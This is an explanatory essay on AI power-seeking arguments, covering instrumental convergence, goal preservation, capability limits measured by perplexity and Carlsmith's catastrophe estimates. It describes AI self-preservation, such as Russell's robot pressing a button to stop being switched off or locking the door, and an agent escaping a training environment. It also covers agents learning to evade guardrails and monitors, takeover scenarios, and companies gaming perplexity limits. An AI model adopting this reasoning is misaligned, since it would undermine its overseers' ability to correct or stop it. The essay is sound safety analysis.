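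These relations also cover some of Bostrom's convergent means. A dead agent has only one lottery left. If it could have had the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power as death, and usually more. Free information can't reduce an agent's power, since the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney accepts that both arguments are idealised, and that the argument for resources is more so, because it assumes that money or computing power helps with every end. He also accepts that inclusion and interiority will rarely rank an agent's real options, since most actions close off something that others would have left open.

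### Choices that power can't rank

We might hope for a better measure that ranks every pair of positions and always tells us which a random agent is more likely to choose. Tarsney proves that there isn't one. With three outcomes, the proof compares these positions:

- **Remove:** the agent rules out one outcome, and the other two each have a probability of 1/2.
- **Boost:** the agent raises one outcome to a probability of 3/5, and the other two each have 1/5.

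An agent that is easy to please might assign the outcomes utilities of 0, 1 and 1. Its expected utility is 1 if it removes the bad outcome and 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 if it boosts a good one, so it prefers to remove. An agent that is hard to please might assign utilities of 1, 0 and 0. Its expected utility is 1/2 if it removes a bad outcome and 3/5 if it boosts the good one, so it prefers to boost.

Suppose that almost all random agents are easy to please, and each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the bad one. These agents will nearly always choose Remove. If almost all are hard to please, they will nearly always choose Boost. Both distributions treat the outcomes impartially, so both satisfy Tarsney's assumptions. Any ranking that puts one position above the other, or treats them as equal, will lead to a false prediction about at least one of these groups.

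If the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one x, Remove has an expected value of (1 + x)/2 and Boost has an expected value of 3/5 + x/5, so an agent prefers Remove when x is above 1/3. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, two thirds of agents choose Remove. But this assumes something about which goals agents are likely to have, which we can't infer from total ignorance.

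### Why near-absolute power is different

An agent has absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, if it can bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no position can be better for it, because it can choose its favourite outcome. Real agents will never have this much power, but small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility. For example, if an agent's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0, and it can bring about any outcome with 99% probability, it can achieve an expected utility of at least 0.99.

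The hard-to-please agent would therefore gain a lot by moving from Boost, which is worth 0.6 to it, to near-absolute power. If a failed attempt is worth 0, it should try if its chance of success is above about 61%. The easy-to-please agent has no reason to try, because it can already get a utility of 1 from Remove. Tarsney allows for exceptions like this, and for agents that would have to give up a great deal to gain power, but most other agents will find near-absolute power tempting.

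The prediction is weaker for a world like ours, with many powerful parties. Nobody comes close to absolute power, and seeking power is risky and rules out some things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power is more than enough to worry about. He thinks it would be most useful to calculate how often agents would seek power when their chance of success is limited and failure would leave them much worse off. That would require a good reason to think some goals are more likely than others.

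### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

In arguing for a bias towards keeping desires, Gallow assumes, as Omohundro and Häggström did, that an agent judges a change to its desires by the desires it has now. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Arguments for instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality. Their example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents her with it. She abandons this goal on Monday night and turns down a friend's cake on Tuesday. She no longer has the goal by then, so on their view she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has.

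Critics object that Marian makes her mistake on Monday, when she still wants the wall to be blue but fails to take a necessary step by letting her goal of painting it lapse. Southan, Ward and Semler reply that this case is special because the missing step is keeping the goal itself. They argue that means-rationality doesn't forbid an agent from setting itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes. But people often care about what happens after their goals are gone. A woman who wants her children to inherit her house has a good reason to write a will, even though she will have no goals at all when it takes effect.

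Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify how the agent evaluates the future. *The Veto Variable* summarises an analysis by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter (2016) that distinguishes three agent designs. Suppose a machine makes 10 paperclips a day for 10 days. After the first day, it could switch to wanting cakes and bake 50 a day.

- If it judges the whole future by its current goal, keeping the goal is worth 100 and switching is worth 10. It keeps the goal.
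- If it judges each day by whatever goal it will have on that day, keeping is worth 100 and switching is worth 10 + 9 × 50 = 460. It switches.
- If it doesn't take into account that a new goal would change its behaviour, it is indifferent and may switch by accident.

Southan denies that the argument covers only short-sighted agents. He also says it isn't a prediction about what an AI system will do, and accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. A commenter argued that AI systems will probably protect their goals anyway, since people protect their values, current models seem to do so to some degree, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that this reasoning depends on future systems resembling people or current models. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would also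 hold for a completely alien mind.

An agent can therefore tend to keep its goals, as Gallow finds, even if rationality doesn't require it to. Tarsney sets the question aside by assuming that agents are certain their utilities won't change.

### Why the two treatments differ

Some of the disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney is only apparent, because they compare different things. Gallow compares taking today's prize with waiting to take the prize on day seven, and finds the odds even. Tarsney compares taking today's prize with everything that waiting makes possible, and finds waiting more likely. Gallow agrees with that result, which is the bias towards later choices that he himself describes.

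Tarsney and Gallow disagree about survival because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney supposes that an agent can get the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing as it would get by dying. Gallow treats being alive and idle as a different outcome from being dead, and a random agent may prefer to be dead. Neither option includes the other on Gallow's description, so Tarsney's result about inclusion doesn't apply. Tarsney briefly considers agents that care about their own actions in this way. He thinks that under total ignorance, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so random agents might still seek power more often than not. He leaves a full answer to later work.

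Gallow's stronger assumptions also settle some cases that Tarsney leaves open, such as the choice between Remove and Boost. Symmetry and independence make an agent with utilities of 1, x and 0 as likely as one with utilities of 1, 1 − x and 0. The middle outcome is worth at least 1/2 to one of the two, and Remove is better whenever that outcome is worth more than 1/3. So at least half of all random agents choose Remove. Tarsney has the better account of ignorance, since knowing nothing about an agent gives us no reason to think that easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents are equally common.

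### Trained systems are not random agents

Gallow and Tarsney don't claim to describe the AI systems that companies actually train. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, but he considers it a fair objection that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to have any other particular desire. Tarsney doesn't argue that real systems' goals will be close to random, and allows that these systems may predictably dislike seeking power. Thorstad expects errors in what systems learn to become rarer and less varied as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of situations. We can't test this prediction about training by counting possible desires.

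Under Gallow's independence assumption, we could not learn about a system by watching it. After the system had accepted shutdown in 1,000 tests, the chance that it would accept in a new situation would still be 50%. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that every goal that fits the training is equally likely has a similar effect. Tarsney's assumptions allow us to learn from the tests, but then we no longer think that every outcome is equally likely to be the system's favourite, so his results about random agents no longer apply.

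## Whether withholding dangerous qualities is usable advice

Companies choose how to train their AI systems, so a natural reply to the power-seeking argument is that they should leave the dangerous qualities out. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives this advice in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018). He offers "Don't build one" as the solution to an imaginary Doomsday Computer that is malevolent, universally empowered, always on and tamper-proof.

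Pinker, like Bostrom, separates intelligence from motivation, and he thinks fears of a robot uprising confuse the two. He argues that natural selection combined reasoning in humans with a drive to dominate rivals and amass resources, but a designed system needn't have that drive. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, make a similar argument in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They write that intelligence doesn't generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do". Orangutans, for example, are very intelligent, but they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance.

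This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence brings a desire for power for its own sake. But Omohundro and Bostrom argued that a system without that desire could still seek power as a means to some harmless goal.

### Coffee and brakes

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the Facebook discussion in which commenters raised this point when LeCun shared the article. Russell returned to his coffee-fetching robot and gave the robot a button that switches off the person who might switch it off. The robot's only reward comes from the coffee, so its best policy includes pressing the button.

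Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the person switches the robot off. Leaving the person alone is then worth 0.99 and pressing the button is worth 1. If the designers subtract 0.02 for pressing the button, pressing it is worth 0.98 and the robot leaves the person alone. Russell is therefore right about the problem he described, but a safeguard in the objective changes the answer, as LeCun argued. LeCun compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would kill people, but he doubted that anyone would be stupid enough to build one. Zador added that a real robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, which could deter it as the penalty does.

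But the robot could also lock the kitchen door, which a penalty for pressing the button doesn't cover. Zador himself suggested that an omnipotent robot could put a forcefield around its off switch and wouldn't need to kill anyone. Russell replied that he wanted to prevent this too. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there were too many such caveats to write each one into an objective.

Turner's *review of debate on instrumental convergence* complains that nobody in the discussion realised they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given their beliefs about an agent's possible objectives. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, thought the disagreement was partly about acceptable risk. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing misaligned values and Russell wasn't.

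Pinker considers stories about disastrous paperclip makers self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to build an omnipotent AI but foolish enough to put it in charge untested, and an AI that can rewire brains but can't understand what its makers meant. His objection about the AI conflicts with his own distinction between intelligence and motivation. If goals are separate from intelligence, an AI could understand exactly what its makers meant and still pursue something else. His objection about the people is a prediction that developers will be careful, which he supports mainly by comparing AI with other technologies that engineers test and adjust.

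### When the advice is empty

If a "dangerous quality" is whatever leads to harm, then "don't build AI with dangerous qualities" means "don't build AI with anything that leads to harm". Anyone who follows this advice is certain to avoid harm, but an engineer can't use it to decide what to do. The advice has the same fault as defining superintelligence as able to overthrow governments and then warning that it could.

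Pinker's Doomsday Computer is an example, since its description includes malevolence and universal power. LeCun and Zador cite Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. Designers cannot use this law until someone explains how the robot would recognise harm and what training would make it obey.

Pinker also quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because that is what building bridges means. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State meant it to stay up, but it fell in November 1940, four months after it opened, because they hadn't understood how a steady wind could make its light, flexible deck twist. Later engineers could use advice about stiffness and wind-tunnel tests, but telling them not to build a bridge that falls down wouldn't have helped.

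"Fit brakes" is much better advice. A mechanic can check for brakes before the car moves, the car is still useful with them, and manufacturers can and do fit them. Advice to withhold a quality from AI needs to meet similar conditions:

1. People can identify the quality before it causes harm.
2. They can separate it from what makes the system useful.
3. Those who build AI can leave it out, and will.

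### Proposals that name a quality

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) suggests doing without open-ended goals. Drexler describes a world of AI services, each of which performs a bounded task, such as translating a contract or designing a circuit, with bounded time and resources. Together, these services could do whatever a single general agent could do, including research that improves AI.

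*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes withholding agency. Its "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but wouldn't act to bring anything about. Developers could also use it as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and the software would block the action if the probability was too high.

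In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre advises against building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Some systems have only part of this combination. A self-driving car is autonomous and good at its task, but it can't do much else. A simple chatbot has broad knowledge but waits for the next question.

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) focus on autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank systems by how much control people give up. The lowest level is a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next, and the highest is one that writes and runs new code. They argue that the risks to people increase with each level.

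### Recognising the quality in time

All of these are more informative than "don't build anything harmful", but some of the qualities are much easier to identify than others. A company can check a service's time limit, budget and permissions before the service starts work. It can also check whether a model can run the code it writes. These are facts about the software around the model, so checking them doesn't require knowing the model's goals.

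Establishing that a Scientist AI has no goals is harder. Suppose a bank is in trouble and the system publicly gives it a 90% chance of failing. Depositors might then withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. If developers reward the system for accuracy on such questions, they also reward it for influencing events. To avoid this, they would have to score it only on events its answers can't affect, and then check whether training had produced a pure predictor.

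Aguirre's three qualities are matters of degree, so a rule against combining them needs thresholds. He proposes caps on the computation used to train and run models, which inspectors can measure. But if better algorithms each year halve the computation needed for a given level of performance, after three years a model within the cap can do what would once have taken eight times as much computation.

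The 2019 discussion includes a real case of a company recognising a harmful objective too late. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He saw this as the ordinary kind of correction societies make when a law or an incentive has bad side effects. Russell answered that the example proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

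LeCun is right that people can often repair an objective after it does some damage. That is a reason to build systems whose objectives we can change, but repairing an objective afterward doesn't withhold the dangerous quality. Bengio added that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

### Keeping the system useful

A translation service works just as well without long-term plans, but running a company with such services requires someone to decide which one to call next. A person can make those decisions, which keeps the system bounded but limits it to a human pace. Giving them to another AI system with a standing instruction to increase profits brings back the open-ended goal that Drexler wanted to avoid. A user could similarly turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and then carrying out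 the answer.

Keeping people in control can be expensive. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all takes about 83 hours of work a day. Few companies would pay this alignment tax for routine work, though they might for a small number of important decisions.

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose could be much less burdensome. Suppose one of those 10,000 daily actions is harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. On average, it then stops about 100 harmless actions a day and lets through one harmful action every 100 days. The agent keeps nearly all of its usefulness, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how bad that one action could be. But this approach allows agents and tries to block their harmful actions instead of withholding agency, and it works less well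 if an agent learns which harmful actions the guardrail tends to miss.

### Leaving it out

In 2019, LeCun could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance, and the systems could not then depart from what they had learned. Companies now sell agents that write and run their own code, and these agents are at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale of autonomy. Pinker wrote in 2018 that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, partly because it would be "commercially dubious". Several of the largest AI companies now say they are building it.

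Competition makes restraint difficult even for a company that would like everyone to hold back. Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both leave out a profitable but dangerous quality. If only one includes it, that company earns 15 and its rival earns 2. If both include it, they earn 6 each. A company that cares only about earnings does better by including the quality, whatever its rival does.

A fine can change this only if violators expect to lose more than 5. A fine of 20 is enough if inspectors catch 30% of violations, because the expected loss is then 6. If they catch only 20%, the expected loss is 4 and each company still has a reason to cheat.

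The advice can also fail if even one developer ignores it. In the 2019 discussion, Bengio asked how anyone could guarantee that no individual would release a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed. If 20 developers each have an independent 1% chance of doing so in a given year, there is about an 18% chance that at least one will.

As a backup for such cases, LeCun proposed building a machine designed solely to neutralise a rogue AI. He claimed it would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. He compared it to a police force with authority only over AI systems. That may be sensible, but it no longer relies only on leaving dangerous qualities out, since the police machine would need the ability to overpower a superintelligent system. Bengio took Russell to be worried that such machines would be armed and could be misaligned too.

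### A limit measured by perplexity

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

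The suggested measure is perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called the pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(token given the tokens before it)

Tokens are words or parts of words, and N is the number of tokens in the test. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, its log-perplexity is ln 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions.

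OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms per token, a model's typical probability for the correct token rose from about 37% at 0.99 to about 47% at 0.76.

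Perplexity does well on the first condition in one respect, because a company can measure it before releasing a model or giving it any tools. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a cap on computation misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one of the measures we need. But it can identify a dangerous model only if danger increases as perplexity falls.

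Anthropic's chief science officer disputes this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's data and finds loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. It doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives figures for four OpenAI models:

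| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against a loss below 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

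Kaplan's second objection is that companies can alter a model's perplexity by changing how they set up training or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens.

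A company could also cheat less obviously. Suppose the limit is 0.80 and a model scores 0.70. Once in every 100 tokens, the company could make the model divide the probability it gives the correct token by a million. This would raise the average by ln(1,000,000)/100, or about 0.14, so the model would score 0.84 and pass while remaining almost as useful as before. Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors would catch blatant tricks, perhaps by briefly training the model to recover what the company had hidden. They are less sure that everyone would agree on what counts as cheating.

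The third objection is that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. If models become persistent because they are rewarded for finishing long tasks, the limit would restrict their general knowledge while encouraging the kind of training more likely to give them goals. But a less capable system would still be less likely to succeed if it tried to seize power, so the limit could reduce the danger even if it didn't make an attempt less likely.

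Kaplan's objections are most damaging to a limit based on perplexity alone. Pachocki suggested using "perplexity and other measurements", and he himself listed the gains from outside pretraining among the proposal's difficulties. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is much closer to a dangerous quality than skill at predicting text, and is rarely needed for useful work.

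General capability does badly on the second condition, because it is what customers pay for. OpenAI in effect accepts this loss while safeguards are inadequate. Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, so capabilities could jump if it was lifted or one company broke it. They also find it plausible that further training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build even smarter systems despite the limit. They support the proposal anyway, because it would buy time and companies could add other limits later.

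OpenAI recognises the problem of competition and wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. It says pausing work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, came "at a real competitive cost". But as Constantin reports, its proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get all the leading developers to agree.

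In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a fair criticism of the two principles on their own. If "sufficient safeguards" means whatever safeguards turn out to be enough, the rule is as empty as Pinker's advice about the Doomsday Computer. Suppose instead that no company could train a model below 0.70 until outside testers caught at least 95% of planted attempts to evade monitoring. Kaplan's objections would still apply, but a company could tell whether it was following the rule.

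## A catastrophe argument whose premises can be tested separately

An argument for catastrophe, like a safety rule, is easier to judge when people can check each part on its own. Carlsmith designed his 2021 report with this in mind. It concerns AI systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring a lot of power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion.
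- **Agentic planning:** they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** that model represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people.

Carlsmith calls these APS systems. The definition passes the substitution test because a system could have all three properties without wanting power or being able to get it. For example, a historian may understand coups very well without wanting to stage one. The first property mentions power, but being better than anyone else at engineering does not guarantee the ability to defeat an army.

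### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what will happen by 2070. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would raise or lower its probability | How it could be false even if the earlier premises are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | Technology forecast | Agents that outdo experts on long research projects would raise it. A long stall despite heavy investment would lower it. | Systems might do brilliant technical work but understand little about power |
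| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | Economics | Customers who pay much more for agents than for simple tools would raise it. Cheap specialised services that do the same work would lower it. | Bounded services like Drexler's might be enough |
| 3. Safe APS systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | Engineering | Models that behave well only in tests would raise it. Training that reliably prevents power-seeking in new situations would lower it. | Developers might find it easy to train power-seeking away |
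| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | Behaviour in use, and safeguards | A series of ever costlier incidents would raise it. Companies that fix the causes of small failures would lower it. | Early failures might frighten companies into holding systems back |
| 5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | A contest between AI systems and society | Systems that survive serious attempts to shut them down would raise it. Defenders who contain such systems would lower it. | People might regain control after enormous losses |
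| 6. This will be an existential catastrophe | Mostly ethics | Reasons to expect a worthless future under AI control would raise it. Reasons to expect a good one would lower it. | The systems that took over might create a good future |

The third premise is that it is harder to build a system that doesn't seek power in unintended ways on any input it receives in use than to build one that does but still looks good enough for someone to deploy. Carlsmith illustrates the temptation to deploy an unsafe system with genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and design vaccines in return for food and entertainment. They don't care about helping, and would take power if it got them more food. A new pandemic would still create strong pressure to give them a laboratory.

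A person could accept any one of the six premises without expecting a catastrophe. For example, they could accept the second but reject the third, or accept the sixth while being sure that AI will never disempower anyone.

### Multiplying the probabilities

The probability that all six are true is:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

To estimate the fifth probability, for example, we have to imagine that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas, and then ask how likely things are to get far worse.

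In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) compared his estimates with those of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The company Good Judgment had asked them to review his report.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
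| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safety much harder | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, but multiplying the probabilities through the fourth still gives similar results for both. They mainly disagree about whether people could recover from a disaster on that scale, and about how bad permanent disempowerment would be. Carlsmith considers the second question largely ethical and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. He changed his overall estimate only slightly in response to their review.

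Carlsmith never treated his 5% as precise. Using low and high figures for each premise, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gives a "double-digit" probability that AI will destroy humanity's future, but unlike before, he doesn't specify a date.

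If one probability changes and the others stay the same, the total changes in proportion. Raising the third premise from 40% to 80% doubles Carlsmith's 2021 total to about 10.3%. Lowering the sixth from 95% to the superforecasters' 40% reduces it to about 2.2%.

The first two premises have become much easier to accept since 2021, now that companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. But even if both were certain, multiplying Carlsmith's other four figures would give an overall probability of only 9.9%. More evidence of capability would raise the overall probability above that only if it also changed our view of how systems behave or how well people can respond. It may well do so, because Carlsmith points out that rapid progress leaves less time to learn from failures, which would make the later premises more likely too.

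### When the premises are correlated

A common mistake is to estimate each premise separately, without imagining that the earlier ones are true. Suppose AI systems are either hard or easy to align, with equal probability. If they are hard to align, premises 3, 4 and 5 each have a probability of 80%, and if they are easy, 10%. Each premise then has an overall probability of 45%, and multiplying these gives 9%. But the correct answer is:

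0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 26%

The first method goes wrong because anyone who learns that premise 3 is true should become more confident that the systems are hard to align, and so more confident in premises 4 and 5.

Correlation can also lower the total. A frightening accident makes governments more likely to act, and Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. He doesn't rely on this, because training a system not to lie may only teach it to avoid lies that people detect. More capable systems may also visibly misbehave less often, whether or not they are safer.

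Long arguments can also produce overall probabilities that are too low because cautious people avoid giving any premise a very high probability. Suppose each of 10 premises has a 99% chance of being true given the earlier ones, so the whole argument has about a 90% chance. Someone who never goes above 90% for any premise would give the whole argument at most about 35%. Critics call mistakes like these the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith replies that using very few premises has the opposite danger, since it can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he wrote a version with three premises, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%.

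Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave 85%, 95% and 95% for the same three premises, which multiply to 77%. The method can't explain a difference this large. Soares thinks a system that reasoned well enough could design microscopic machines that spread silently and kill everyone at once. Carlsmith doubts that such technology has to arrive all at once, since the first planes flew only a few hundred feet and took years to improve enough to cross the Atlantic. We could partly test this by seeing whether AI designs for complicated molecular machines work the first time or need years of laboratory tests.

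Other reviewers of Carlsmith's report differed even more. Thorstad gave the third premise a probability of 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, and put the whole argument at 0.00002%. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 44%, but he put the whole argument at 65% because he was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy.

### Other ways to reach the conclusion

The conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity even if there were little money in it, or deploy an unsafe one by accident. Carlsmith therefore regards his overall estimate as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070.

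The EA Forum post *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's approach with one that Soares later took. In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe requires six conditions to all be true, while in Soares's model any one of several conditions is enough. If there are four independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

Both approaches give the same answer if every probability is estimated correctly, even though the second sounds more pessimistic. Trying both is still worthwhile in practice, because the first makes it easy to forget alternative routes and the second makes it easy to forget how much each route requires.

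### Grace's gaps

Katja Grace of AI Impacts examined a shorter argument with three premises, about goal-directed systems, bad goals and a bad future, which her group also set out elsewhere. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists places where the argument seems incomplete and describes what the world might look like if each gap turned out to matter.

Several gaps concern the word "goal-directed". Companies have reason to want systems that pursue goals, but not necessarily ones that seize every opportunity to advance those goals. Grace imagines an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable by forecasting sales and making strategic plans. It doesn't invent technology to manipulate everyone's brains, because its designers didn't build it to behave that way. If more zealous systems keep causing trouble, customers will avoid them, just as employers often prefer staff who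 follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

One commenter replied that the more groups build advanced AI, the more likely one of them is to build a zealous system. The limited systems would then have to defend us against it, although they might never consider the kinds of plans it would use. This is a good reply to anyone who expects the market to remove the danger completely. But the danger would then depend on Carlsmith's fifth premise, because the zealous system might be the only one among many capable systems that people still control.

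Another gap AI Impacts raises is that an AI's values might differ from ours no more than people's values already differ from one another. Grace adds that nobody knows how large a difference it would take to cause a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky has argued that small omissions from an AI's values can be disastrous. If an AI had all our values except a dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with endless repetitions of a single perfect moment. Grace compares this to drawing a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but image generators that have learned from many photographs hardly ever leave it out. An AI that learns values from a great many examples might not leave out the dislike of boredom either.

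Soares was unconvinced, because an AI asked for the most facelike image possible doesn't produce anything that looks human. Grace is describing a generator, which produces a typical face, while Soares means a search for the image that a face detector scores highest. Such a search can find strange images that exploit the detector's mistakes. An AI that searched just as hard for the future that best fitted its idea of "good" might find one that exploits mistakes in that idea.

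Other commenters doubted that agents choose this way, since someone who wants a loving relationship doesn't look for whatever would most strongly activate their concept of one. Researchers could test part of this disagreement by training a model to score essays, having it pick the highest-scoring essay out of 10 and then out of 10 million, and asking people to judge both winners. If the second winner is much worse than its score suggests, that supports Soares's worry about intense searches.

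Grace also objected that the argument proves too much, since it would seem to apply to corporations, which can also do more than any one person and have goals of their own. Soares replied that people can't combine into a superintelligent corporation. Grace concluded that the risk is a reasonable concern, but didn't see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

### Amodei's weaker argument

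Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar position in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He criticises the claim that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power. According to that claim, a model that learns to complete many different tasks will learn that power helps with all of them, and will then seek it in the real world. Amodei thinks people who argue this mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for a proof.

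He objects most to the assumption that a model pursues a single narrow goal and works out everything else from it. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations and characters from their training text. Later training seems mostly to select among these characters. It can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

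Amodei still considers the danger real, for reasons that don't depend on instrumental convergence. The argument he prefers has four premises:

1. Training often produces behaviour that developers didn't intend.
2. Some of this behaviour will be coherent and persistent.
3. Some of the persistent behaviour will be destructive.
4. Models will become capable enough for such behaviour to threaten humanity, and people may fail to prevent it.

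A model might, for example, imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that humanity deserves to die for the way it treats animals. It might also have a character that enjoys power for its own sake, as some people like the idea of being an evil mastermind. Amodei doesn't expect other AI systems to be enough of a defence, because companies train their models in similar ways and the same fault may appear in many at once.

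Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accuses him of attacking a straw man. Pessimists often talk about a machine that wants only paperclips because the example is simple. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the number of goals makes no difference. A machine that values each paperclip at 2 and each staple at 3 still benefits from more steel. Mowshowitz adds that a system guided by virtues or rules would usually also want more power. He expects the complicated psychology of current models to disappear as they become more capable and come closer to acting optimally.

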